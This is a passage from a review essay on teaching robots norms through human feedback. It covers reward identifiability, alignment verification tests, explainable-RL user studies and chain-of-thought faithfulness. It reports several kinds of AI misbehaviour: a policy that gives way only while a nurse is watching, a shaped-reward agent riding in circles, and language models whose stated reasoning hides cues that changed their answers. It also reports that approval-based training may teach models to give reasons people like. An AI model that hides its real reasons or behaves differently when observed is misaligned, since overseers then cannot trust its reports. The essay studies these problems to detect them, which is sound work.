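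The results would probably be less clear in a real network. The two directions may overlap, because the robot nearly always met gowns and people together. Suppose both have length 1, their dot product is 0.6, and the activations are simply their sum. Removing "person" would then also reduce the reading along "gown" from 1.6 to 0.64. The robot might stop less often, and the engineer could wrongly conclude that it had been responding to people. If the network detects gowns in several places, as the maze network did with cheese, deleting one "gown" feature might change nothing, and the engineer could wrongly conclude that the policy didn't depend on gowns.

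For a suspicion as specific as this one, testing the robot's behaviour seems simpler than examining its features. To check that the features are "gown" and "person", the engineer needs pictures of patients in ordinary clothes and of gowns on rails, and could show those pictures to the robot instead and see whether it stops. Internal methods are more useful when nobody has a suspicion yet, since a list of features may suggest what to photograph. They can also help when the behaviour is too rare to appear in tests or hasn't appeared yet, as with the 5% of bad training data.

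### A policy taught by teammates

No published study appears to have examined the internals of a policy that learned a norm from human teammates. The closest is *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025), in which agents cooked soup with artificial partners. Some partners were quick at preparing ingredients and others at serving. The agent could direct its partner to either job but was not told which one suited that partner.

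Probes could read a partner's speeds from the agent's memory, and became more accurate as the two worked together. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one who had the opposite strengths, soup production recovered and the agent's memory came to resemble that of agents that had worked with such a partner from the start. Agents that couldn't assign jobs recorded much less about their partners. This suggests that a policy keeps track of a teammate's characteristics when it can use the information. The study involved no norms or human teachers. The researchers also didn't edit the agent's memory, so the study doesn't establish that the agents relied on what the probes found. They propose transplanting memories between runs as a next step.

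*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) trained agents with a reward based on human social norms and compared their behaviour with that of agents without it. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to an agent that has to work out a game's hidden rule from which of its moves the game rejects. The agent's situation is similar to that of a robot whose colleagues object to some of its actions.

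A study to fill this gap could have human teammates teach the same norm to two groups of robots, one that meets only patients in gowns and one that meets patients in varied clothes. The researchers would save each network before and after teaching to see which features changed. They would then remove and add the "gown" and "person" features, with random directions as a control, and measure how much the probability of stopping changes. If the method works, it should reveal a large difference between the groups, including in scenes where both behave perfectly.

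The teammates' own habits deserve the same treatment. *NormGym* (2026) tested whether AI agents can infer norms from other agents, and gave those other agents an irrelevant habit of pausing after every move. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol usually still found the real norm, but in one case where the norm prohibited using a particular door, it took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing. A robot taught on a ward could pick up such a habit from the nurses.

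The policy could also learn to respond to the teacher. The robot receives disapproval only when a nurse is present, so the policy might learn to give way when a nurse is in sight. Researchers could look for a "nurse in sight" feature, remove it during an encounter with a patient, and see whether the robot still gives way.

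## Whether behaviour and feedback can single out one norm

A norm or reward function is identifiable if the available evidence is enough to single it out. If the nurse's feedback fitted only one norm, engineers would have less reason to examine the robot's network. People who want teammates to teach the robot hope that good teaching can supply enough evidence, but people who want to examine the policy doubt it.

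Suppose the robot's software considers two norms equally likely, "give way to people" and "give way to gowns". It assumes that the nurse's button presses match her norm 95% of the time. When the robot stops for a patient in a gown, she will approve with probability 0.95 under either norm. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the norms by the ratio of these probabilities, so after 100 approvals the odds are

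1 × (0.95 / 0.95)¹⁰⁰ = 1

which is where they began. Her mistaken presses don't help either, because 0.05 / 0.05 is also 1.

Then a visitor in ordinary clothes walks onto the ward, the robot stops, and the nurse approves. If her norm is about people, she would approve with probability 0.95. If it is about gowns, she would approve only by mistake, with probability 0.05. The odds are now 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1, in favour of "give way to people".

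If the nurse's presses match her norm only 70% of the time, one visitor moves the odds only to 2.3 to 1, and it takes four visitors to pass 19 to 1. The starting odds matter too. If gowns are so easy to detect that the software began at 9 to 1 in their favour, one visitor and a reliable nurse bring the odds to 19 to 9 in favour of "people", a probability of only 68%.

The software may also have left out the right norm. Suppose the nurse wants the robot to give way to patients, whatever they wear, but not to visitors. She disapproves when it stops for the visitor, and software that considers only people and gowns becomes 95% sure that she cares about gowns. Separating all three norms takes more than one kind of encounter:

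| Encounter | "People" | "Patients" | "Gowns" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient in a gown | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Visitor in ordinary clothes | Stop | Drive on | Drive on |
| Patient in ordinary clothes | Stop | Stop | Drive on |
| Gown on a rail | Drive on | Drive on | Stop |

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning has had this problem from the start. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell pointed out that a large set of reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. One of them gives zero reward everywhere, which makes all actions equally good, so whatever the nurse does is optimal.

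They suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the zero reward, but it can't distinguish a reward based on people from one based on gowns on the original ward, where both make stopping better by the same margin.

Reward shaping, the practice of adding training hints to a reward, produces many more candidates. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which hints are safe in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). For any choice of the state scores Φ, the reward

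R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

has the same best policies as R. For example, suppose a robot can be in the linen store or on the ward. Each step it spends waiting on the ward earns 1, waiting in the store earns 0, and each trip between them costs 1. Let γ be 0.9, Φ(store) be 0 and Φ(ward) be 5. The "total" columns assume that the robot acts as well as it can after the first step.

| First step | Reward R | Total | Shaped reward R′ | Total |
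|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store: go to the ward | −1 | 8 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Store: wait | 0 | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Ward: wait | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Ward: go to the store | −1 | 6.2 | −6 | 1.2 |

Under both rewards, the robot should go to the ward and stay there. Shaping lowers the total for every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so it can't change which action is best. But someone who read only the shaped reward might think leaving the ward was a serious wrong.

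Other hints can change the behaviour. If the robot gets the bonus of 4.5 for going to the ward but loses nothing for leaving, shuttling back and forth is worth 11.3 starting from the ward, while staying there is worth 10. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a real case in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, their form of shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour without further assumptions about the environment.

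### Which ambiguities matter

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats an ambiguity as harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data would give the same result. The ambiguity due to shaping is harmless for finding the best policy, even in a new environment.

Other ambiguities are harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose the robot often passes a closed door, and half the time a patient comes out. One reward function gives 2 if nobody comes out and −2 if somebody does. Another gives 0 either way. Both average 0, so they lead to the same decisions about passing the door, and demonstrations can't distinguish them. On a busier ward, a patient comes out 90% of the time. The first reward function now averages 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.6 and the second still averages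 0, so a robot using the first may take another route while a robot using the second keeps passing the door.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, wherever the new environment responds differently to an action, for any average value you choose, some reward function that fits the old data gives the action that value. The proof applies to rewards that depend on what an action leads to, as in the door example. Data also cannot determine the reward for events that could not happen where people collected them, such as meeting a patient in ordinary clothes on the original ward.

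This helps to explain how inverse reinforcement learning can be useful without finding a unique reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16% to 24%. It recommends routes on much the same roads that the travellers used. Economists often use their data to answer harder questions. In one study, they inferred Danish car owners' preferences under a very high tax on new cars, then predicted what people would do under lower taxes that had little historical precedent. Inferring preferences in this way requires assuming that people choose rationally.

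Comparisons of recordings can also be ambiguous. In the earlier self-driving example, a safe trip was worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Someone who always ranks the outcomes in that order would give the same answers if a crash were worth −500. With a 10% risk of crashing, driving is worth 4 on average if a crash is worth −50, but −41 if a crash is worth −500, so the ranking doesn't determine whether the car should drive.

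A person who makes occasional mistakes can reveal more about their values than one who never does. If people choose the worse option less often as the gap in value grows, engineers can infer the size of the gap from how often they choose it. Under the usual formula, someone who prefers one recording 73% of the time values it 1 point higher, and someone who prefers it 88% of the time values it 2 points higher. But engineers would have to ask the same question many times, and the mistakes would have to follow the formula. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume unlimited data and a correct model of the person.

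Developers of language models use the same kind of formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the standard model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. Adding 3 to the score of every answer to a prompt therefore changes neither the probabilities nor which answer is best. This is why comparisons can't show whether even the best answer is acceptable.

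### Separating values from mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the nurse acts at least roughly in line with her values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what software can infer without this assumption. It has to infer both the person's reward function and the "planner" that turns the reward into behaviour from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function fits any behaviour if there are no restrictions on the planner.

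A nurse who always gives way to patients might, for example, be

- someone who wants patients to have priority and acts on it sensibly
- someone who wants to obstruct patients but always picks the action that serves this aim worst
- someone who wants nothing and gives way out of habit.

Each of the three explanations can fit everything she does on every ward, so no encounter can show which one is right. Her behaviour towards a visitor in ordinary clothes could show whether she responds to people or to gowns, but it would still fit all three explanations.

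Software can't single out the sensible explanation of the nurse's behaviour just by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The perverse nurse takes about as long to describe as the sensible one, because the program only has to reverse the sign of both the reward and the planner. The nurse who acts out of habit is among the simplest explanations, because the program needs little more than a description of her behaviour.

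They also argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of a person is much more complicated. It would have to include biases such as anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that software can learn values. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and want engineers to build them in. One example is the formula that Fisac and colleagues used for a noisily rational human, which rules out the perverse nurse from the start.

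*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is more optimistic, because people's values support one another. We can infer that people would dislike an unprecedented catastrophe, without seeing them react to one, because it would damage other things they care about. Similarly, a nurse who wants her patients to recover presumably doesn't want a robot to hit them when they are wearing ordinary clothes. Software that used this information could favour a norm about people over one about gowns before any visitor arrived. But the inference assumes that she wants the means to her ends, which is a normative assumption, though a very plausible one.

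*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known. The nurse could drive the robot around a test course with a published scoring system, and the software would learn how her driving relates to the score, then use that relationship to interpret her driving on the ward. This replaces a guess about her planner with data, as long as she tries to score points on the course and makes similar mistakes on the ward.

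### Choosing more informative cases

Supporters of cooperative learning can accept that the 100 encounters with gowned patients taught the robot nothing about gowns. Instead of waiting for a visitor, the nurse can ask a colleague in ordinary clothes to step in front of the robot. The shared reward gives her a reason to do this, but she first has to suspect the mistake. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* warns that keeping track of a robot's beliefs may be too hard for people. The robot could instead ask about the encounter on which its candidate norms differ most. It would then find the right question by itself, if "gowns" was one of the candidates.

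Evidence from several environments also helps. *Value Alignment Verification* cites a proof by Amin and Singh that a learner who can design the environments can find another agent's reward to a chosen precision, using a number of environments that grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives a more recent theorem that applies directly to human feedback. It divides a reward model's input into factors that affect the reward and spurious factors that don't. If the environments differ enough in the spurious factors, and only in those, a suitable learner can recover the factors that affect the reward, possibly in a different form but without losing information.

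On this account, the hospital should train the robot with patients who dress differently. It would be safer to vary the clothes and keep the same nurse than to use several wards, because the theorem also requires the same norm everywhere, and Alkoby and colleagues developed STAR because norms differ between teams. If staff on a second ward let robots overtake patients, their feedback will differ for reasons unrelated to clothing.

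### Acting without knowing the norm

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that when no more evidence is available, most algorithms pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions that fit.

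Suppose the robot moves to a ward where it will meet one visitor and one gown on a rail. If the gowns there are sterile, "give way to gowns" could be the intended norm. The penalty is 1 for a needless stop, 4 for brushing against a sterile gown, and 10 for hitting a person.

| Policy | Loss if the norm is "people" | Loss if the norm is "gowns" | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for people | 0 | 5 | 5 |
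| Stop for gowns | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Stop for either | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robot should stop for either, which keeps the loss from the ambiguity to at most 1. Lazzati and Metelli use this smallest worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the feedback is for the task. If deliveries were so urgent that a needless stop meant a loss of 6, stopping for either would still be the best choice, but the smallest worst-case loss would rise to 6, and the hospital might decide it needed more feedback before using the robot.

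### A short test of alignment

The hospital may not need to know the robot's reward function. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider, Dragan and Niekum test only whether the robot's policy is among the best by the human's reward function, and they compare their procedure to a driving test. Robots with the original and the shaped rewards in the linen example would both rightly pass.

The test can be short because it assumes that the robot is rational, which here means that it takes only the best actions under some reward function. It also relies on the weighted sum of shared features mentioned earlier. For every right action a and wrong action b in the same state, the robot's weights w′ must satisfy

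w′ · [Φ(a) − Φ(b)] > 0

where Φ(a) now means the list of features the robot can expect to collect after action a. Many of these conditions follow from others, so the tester can leave them out. The zero reward fails because the left side is 0, and a robot with that reward could indeed do anything.

In one example, a robot crosses an island. The human's reward function gives 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for each square of water. It is enough to ask whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary squares, and whether it prefers ordinary squares to water. The robot's reward weights don't have to match the human's.

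Let p be the robot's reward for stopping for a person, g its reward for stopping for a gown, and 1 the penalty for a delay. If every patient on the hospital ward wears a gown, the test requires only that p + g > 1. A robot with p = 5 and g = 0 passes, and so does one with p = 0 and g = 5. Both results are correct, because both robots behave perfectly on that ward. Adding a patient in ordinary clothes to the test adds the condition p > 1, which the second robot fails.

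Mahmud and colleagues object that such tests can't verify how a robot will perform in novel situations. Brown and colleagues partly answer this objection by proving that a test in two environments can establish whether a rational robot is approximately aligned in every environment with the same states and human reward function. But the tester must be free to construct any environment and must see the robot's whole policy in both test environments, which no hospital could arrange.

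They also proved that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment if the tester knows nothing about how the policy works. For instance, a robot that stops for patients 99% of the time has a 37% chance of stopping every time in 100 tests. The assumption of rationality excludes such a robot, but a trained neural network may not satisfy that assumption.

A rational AI can be unpredictable in a new setting even when its goal is known. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and doctors now want to use the AI for patients taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has observed. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these new patients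 and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. Nobody can tell from the AI's past choices which model it uses, so nobody can predict which treatment it will recommend.

Bellot and colleagues derived an exact condition for when past behaviour rules out a choice in a new setting. Roughly, the condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in training. They also proved that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are harmful or fair.

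### What people can supply

Proofs show that the sceptics are right on their main point. Feedback can't separate norms that make the same feedback equally likely, however much of it the nurse gives, and behaviour can't separate a person's values from their irrationality without assumptions about that person. Proofs also show, in support of the other side, that a few well-chosen cases or environments can be enough when those assumptions hold. The remaining disagreement is about whether real teachers can find such cases and respond to them in the way the software is designed for.

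The evidence is limited and not very encouraging. Brown and colleagues tried their tests in a driving simulation where the tester learned the human's values from preferences between trajectories. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate. Milli and Dragan's participants, who were trying to teach, also departed from the model the pragmatic robot used to interpret them.

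Some informative cases are also hard to stage. Mahmud and colleagues point out that some situations may be impractical or risky to demonstrate. For example, a nurse shouldn't send a frail patient in front of a robot to see whether it stops. Using a colleague in ordinary clothes would be safer, but it wouldn't show whether the norm is to stop for patients or for people in gowns, since neither norm requires the robot to stop for that colleague. To distinguish the two norms, the nurse could show the robot a recording of a patient in ordinary clothes and tell it what it should have done.

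## Whether explanations show people what was learned

An explanation can fail to help the nurse in two ways. The robot's screen might mislead her by showing "Stopped for patient" when the robot stopped for the gown. Or it might correctly list all forty reward weights while she is helping someone out of bed and has no time to read them. Researchers therefore have to check both whether an explanation is faithful to the policy and whether it makes a person better at judging or correcting the agent.

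*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and separates policies that people can read directly from explanations produced after training. If the agent acts on the same decision tree that the person reads, the explanation is faithful by design, so an experiment can focus on whether it helps.

### Reading and editing a partner's policy

Paleja and colleagues ran such an experiment with their control trees in the soup-cooking game. They randomly assigned 50 people to five groups of ten:

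- The editing group saw the partner's tree after each round and could change it.
- The retraining group saw a tree that the software had updated. After each round, it fitted a model to the participant's play and spent five minutes adapting the partner to that model.
- The viewing group saw a tree that never changed.
- The hidden-tree group played with the same unchanging tree but never saw it.
- The network group played with a neural network that nobody could read.

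Each person played four rounds in each of the two kitchens described earlier, and the researchers compared the best score that each person reached.

| Comparison | Kitchen with a barrier | Kitchen with optional cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Network and the three groups that couldn't edit | Network better than all three | Network better than all three |
| Network and editing | Network better | No significant difference |
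| Editing and the other three tree groups | No significant difference | Editing better than all three |
| Viewing and hidden tree | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The last row is the cleanest test of explanation, because both groups had the same partner and only one group could see its policy, shown as a tree. Seeing the tree didn't raise scores, but this is weak evidence that explanation has no benefit. A study with ten people per group will usually fail to detect a difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations. The trees also had only two or three leaves, so people who never saw them may have worked out the partner's habits by playing.

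The network's success is weak evidence that readability harms a team, since the network was already the stronger player in simulations. In the second kitchen, teams in the editing and retraining groups improved significantly between the first round and the last. In the last round alone, when participants were trying for their highest score, the editing group did significantly better than the viewing group, but not significantly better than the other two tree groups. People who already knew about decision trees improved more. Usability scores for the editing screen varied widely, with some below 35 and others above 75.

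Participants could tell whether an edit had worked because they got a score in the next round. A nurse who changes "gown ahead?" to "person ahead?" can't tell this way while every patient on the ward wears a gown, because both tests give the same answer. She would have to see from the tree itself that something was wrong, which participants in the kitchens didn't have to do.

### Explanations during the work

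The cooks read their trees between rounds, with no time limit. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment in which people saw explanations while they worked. A person and a robot had to build a house together in Minecraft. The robot could gather materials and craft parts, but only the person could build.

The researchers first tested understanding on its own. Each of 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with no explanation, ten with a short phrase about what the robot was doing, and ten with the robot's full decision tree. Every two minutes the researchers blanked the screen and asked questions. The explanations made no difference to how well people knew what was happening, since people could already see both players' views. Both kinds of explanation helped people understand the robot's current decisions,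 but only the tree helped them predict what it would do next.

Another 30 people then built the house, which took 89 blocks and other parts, once with each kind of display. The researchers noticed that participants' speeds when building alone fell into two clusters, and they called the faster 17 experts and the slower 13 novices. Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with the tree or no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the display included the robot's guess about what the expert was doing.

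The explanation that best helped people predict the robot's behavior did not produce the fastest teams. The researchers think that experts already understood the robot well enough and lost time reading the explanation. The groups were small, and the researchers decided how to divide them after seeing the building times, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. But an experienced nurse could easily lose time in the same way.

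Participants rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and as a better teammate than the robot without an explanation, even when the tree slowed them down. This was as true of experts as of novices. The researchers had told participants that they would play with three different robots, but all three ran the same program, so the display alone improved the robot's ratings.

### Reward bars and heat maps

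In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people with no training in AI. Their agent played a simple war game in which it repeatedly chose one of four objects to attack. Its value estimates had six components, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. One explanation showed these components as bars for each possible action, like the split Q-values on the ward robot's screen. The other used saliency maps to show how much each estimate changed when the researchers altered an object, for instance by turning a friend into an enemy.

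Participants saw bars, maps, both or neither as explanations of the agent's choices. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did along with any explanation for their group. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. Taken separately, the bars had a clear effect, but the effect of the maps was not statistically significant. No group got better at predicting the agent during the session. On three of the decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. One participant with both complained that it was "confusing all around" to find the main factor. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the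 other three groups combined.

A person can thus give a good account of an agent and still fail to predict it.

The study also contains an accidental test of whether people notice that an agent has learned something wrong. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random, some of those actions hit its own side, and its learning method included the resulting losses in its value estimates. The random actions stopped after training, but the agent's estimates still included heavy penalties for harming friends, even when it was attacking an enemy. Nobody could have seen this error from its choices alone, because it appeared never to attack a friend if it had an alternative.

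Only eight of the 124 participants pointed out the error, and all eight were among the roughly half who had seen the reward bars. About one in eight of those who could have found the error therefore did so. This supports explaining the reward, because the fault was visible in the bars but not in the agent's behaviour. It also shows how much such explanations depend on the reader noticing the fault. More participants might have reported the error if asked directly, since the researchers had asked them to describe the agent's method, not to identify mistakes.

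Saliency maps have a weaker record of showing people what an agent has learned. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man agent's behavior equally well from saliency maps and from plain screenshots. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that the explanations researchers drew from such maps were often subjective and impossible to refute. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and testing each hypothesis by changing the game.

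### How much to tell

In the studies above, people with the most information often did worse than people with less. Sanneman and Shah studied this trade-off directly in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, which compared many kinds of reward explanation in experiments with people. Rewards with more features were harder to understand and took more effort to absorb. Telling people about the reward directly worked well regardless of the number of features, but giving them full or nearly full information raised their workload.

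Abstractions, which group related features, helped people understand second best, after direct information. When the reward was complex, they also reduced workload, and participants liked them better. In later experiments for a doctoral thesis, Sanneman varied how many tasks a person had to do at once and how many agents were doing them. The trade-off between completeness and workload remained. Abstractions still looked promising, but only if they suited the task and the user.

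Choosing a suitable abstraction by hand is difficult, so Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, had software generate the groups. It looks for the grouping that maximises

I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

Here X is the situation, Y is the robot's reward and Z is the group the explanation assigns the situation to. I(Y; Z) measures how much information the group gives about the reward, and I(X; Z) measures how detailed the groups are. Both are in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A larger β favours simpler explanations.

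Suppose the ward robot meets four situations equally often. Stopping earns it 4 for a patient in a gown and 4 for a gown on a rail, but −1 for a patient in ordinary clothes and −1 in an empty corridor. With β at 0.5, three possible explanations compare as follows:

| Explanation | Detail | Information about the reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four situations separately | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
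| Two groups: gown or no gown | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Two groups: person or nobody | 1 bit | 0 bits | −0.5 |

A designer who assumed that the robot had learned the right norm would probably group the situations by whether a person was present. Each group would then contain one reward of 4 and one of −1, so knowing the group wouldn't help predict the reward. The software would instead group the situations by whether a gown was present. The nurse would then find a patient in ordinary clothes in the same group as an empty corridor, which should alarm her. But if the software had data only from the original ward, where the situations were gowned patients and empty corridors, the two groupings would be identical.

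The researchers used a navigation task and a task about collecting coloured samples to test whether the two quantities matter to people. More detailed explanations were associated with higher workload in both tasks. Explanations that allowed more accurate estimates of the reward were associated with better knowledge of its features in both tasks, but with a better grasp of the agent's best behaviour only in the navigation task. The sample task used more complicated pictures, and the researchers conclude that designers must also take care over how they display an abstraction.

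### Helping people to correct the robot

The nurse wants to understand what the policy has learned mainly so that she can correct its mistakes. The study of robot scouts described earlier found that people gave more useful feedback when the scouts explained their proposals. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) reports a similar benefit for demonstrations. A robot with a misaligned reward named the features it was uncertain about, and participants then demonstrated the task. Their demonstrations improved the reward more than those of people who had no guidance or had watched an example of the robot's behaviour.

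Part of the gain may have come from the learning algorithm. When the robot had named a feature, the algorithm assumed that the person had paid attention to it and weighted the demonstration accordingly. It made no such assumption in the other conditions, where nobody knew what people were attending to. The researchers had expected the explanations to reduce participants' workload, but they didn't.

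With explanations, people's demonstrations varied more on the features the robot had not named, which suggests that they were paying less attention to those features. This does little harm if the robot is right about them, but it is worrying for the gown case. A robot that is confidently wrong about gowns would ask about something else, such as doorways, and the nurse might then take less care over gowns, the one feature she needed to correct.

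### When an agent states its reasons

A robot that runs on a language model could tell the nurse in ordinary sentences why it stopped. Many such models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. These sentences are much easier to read than weights or trees, but they don't necessarily describe what produced the answer.

One way to find out is to tamper with the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the text and checked whether the answer changed too. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists their four methods:

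- They asked for an answer without the reasoning. If the answer was the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning.
- They inserted mistakes. An answer that depends on the reasoning should be affected.
- They rephrased the reasoning without altering its meaning, which should leave the answer alone.
- They replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer survived, the content of the reasoning wasn't necessary.

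Models relied heavily on their stated reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. Larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

Tampering with a robot's written reasoning can't show what led the robot to write it. Suppose the ward robot writes "There is a patient ahead, so I should stop." An engineer changes this to "The corridor is empty", and the robot drives on. This shows that its action depended on the sentence. But the robot may have written "patient" only because it saw a gown, which its reasoning doesn't mention.

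Researchers can look for such omissions by planting a cue that they know will affect some answers. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* describes work in which Turpin and colleagues suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the options of a multiple-choice question. These changes could alter a model's answer without appearing in its stated reasoning.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) compared ordinary language models with three reasoning models, which were trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. They added cues to exam questions and checked whether the models described the cues' influence. The reasoning models did so much more reliably than any ordinary model. Chua and Evans also found evidence that training with reward models makes answers less faithful. If so, a robot that learned from people's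 approval of its explanations might learn to give reasons that people like. They warn that their tasks were artificial and covered only one aspect of faithfulness. The models are also nearly two years old now.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions between a model's answers. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether patient A is more urgent than patient B and when asked whether B is more urgent than A, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't have determined the answer. Reasoning models were more faithful on this test too, but not entirely.

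*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews later research that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. A model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out an important factor. Monitorability differed sharply between model families. The paper also cites evidence that a model's private drafts may be more faithful than the text it shows to users.

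Outsiders don't always get to see those drafts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five leading models on moral scenarios with and without extended reasoning, in 3,000 calls. The researchers received complete reasoning from DeepSeek and Qwen3.5, but only summaries from OpenAI and summary-style text from Anthropic. If a hospital used a model that showed only summaries, the program that shortened the chain of thought could drop the mention of a gown, even if the original was faithful.

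### Moral language as a style

Moral explanations are especially difficult to assess because people can judge them by how principled they sound. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) analyses models' moral arguments using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. His highest level, post-conventional, covers appeals to general principles such as rights and justice. The models uniformly used such language, although they cited different principles. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that the language may be a surface effect of alignment training that doesn't reflect what the models believe.

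That would explain why a well-argued answer is poor evidence of a learned norm. The paper also cites a study in which people preferred language models' moral judgements to those of humans, and could tell the two apart only slightly better than chance. A nurse who approved the most principled explanation might be rewarding its style rather than a learned norm.

The planted-cue test could be applied more directly to moral decisions. Suppose researchers give a model 100 triage dilemmas, each with two patients, then repeat them with a note that the head doctor favours the second patient. The model switches to the second patient in 30 dilemmas, and its reasoning mentions the note in 12 of these. The apparent disclosure rate is 12/30, or 40%. But models can change their answers by chance. If five answers switch in the same direction when researchers repeat the dilemmas without the note, only about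 25 of the 30 switches were due to the note, and the rate is nearer 12/25, or 48%. In the other 13 or so cases, the model presumably gave plausible medical reasons for a choice that the note had caused.

### Trust, prediction and finding a wrong norm

Some of these studies measured trust, or how far people were willing to rely on the agent, and others measured related opinions, such as satisfaction with an explanation or liking for a teammate. Such ratings don't measure understanding, since the Minecraft players rated an identical robot more highly when it came with a tree. In the kitchens, ratings generally followed performance, and participants trusted the unreadable network more than the hidden tree. On the ward, a robot that is quick and polite to gowned patients would probably earn a lot of trust.

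Prediction is a better measure, but its value depends on which situations the researchers include. If they ask only about familiar ones, a person can predict every action without knowing the norm behind it. Team scores have the same weakness, because a team can also do well in familiar situations when the person doesn't know the norm.

None of the user studies above was designed to measure whether people can detect a wrong norm. The closest evidence comes from the eight participants who noticed, without being asked, that the war-game agent was overly cautious about hurting its friends. In the experiment with uncertain robots, people corrected a misaligned reward, but the robot had indicated where to look. Practitioners who used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient picked the better of two reward functions more often, but they had a supposed expert's ranking of the behaviour to guide them.

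A study could test detection by asking nurses whether to approve a robot for a ward with visitors. Half would receive a robot that gives way to people, and half a robot that gives way to gowns. All the nurses would watch recordings from the original ward, where the two robots behave identically, so only an explanation could help them tell which one they had. Some would get no explanation, some the reward weights, some the bars for each component, and some a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have to change for the robot to act differently. In this last group, nurses with the faulty robot would be told that it would have driven on if the patient had not been wearing a gown. Counterfactual methods are still uncommon in reinforcement learning, according to Saulières.

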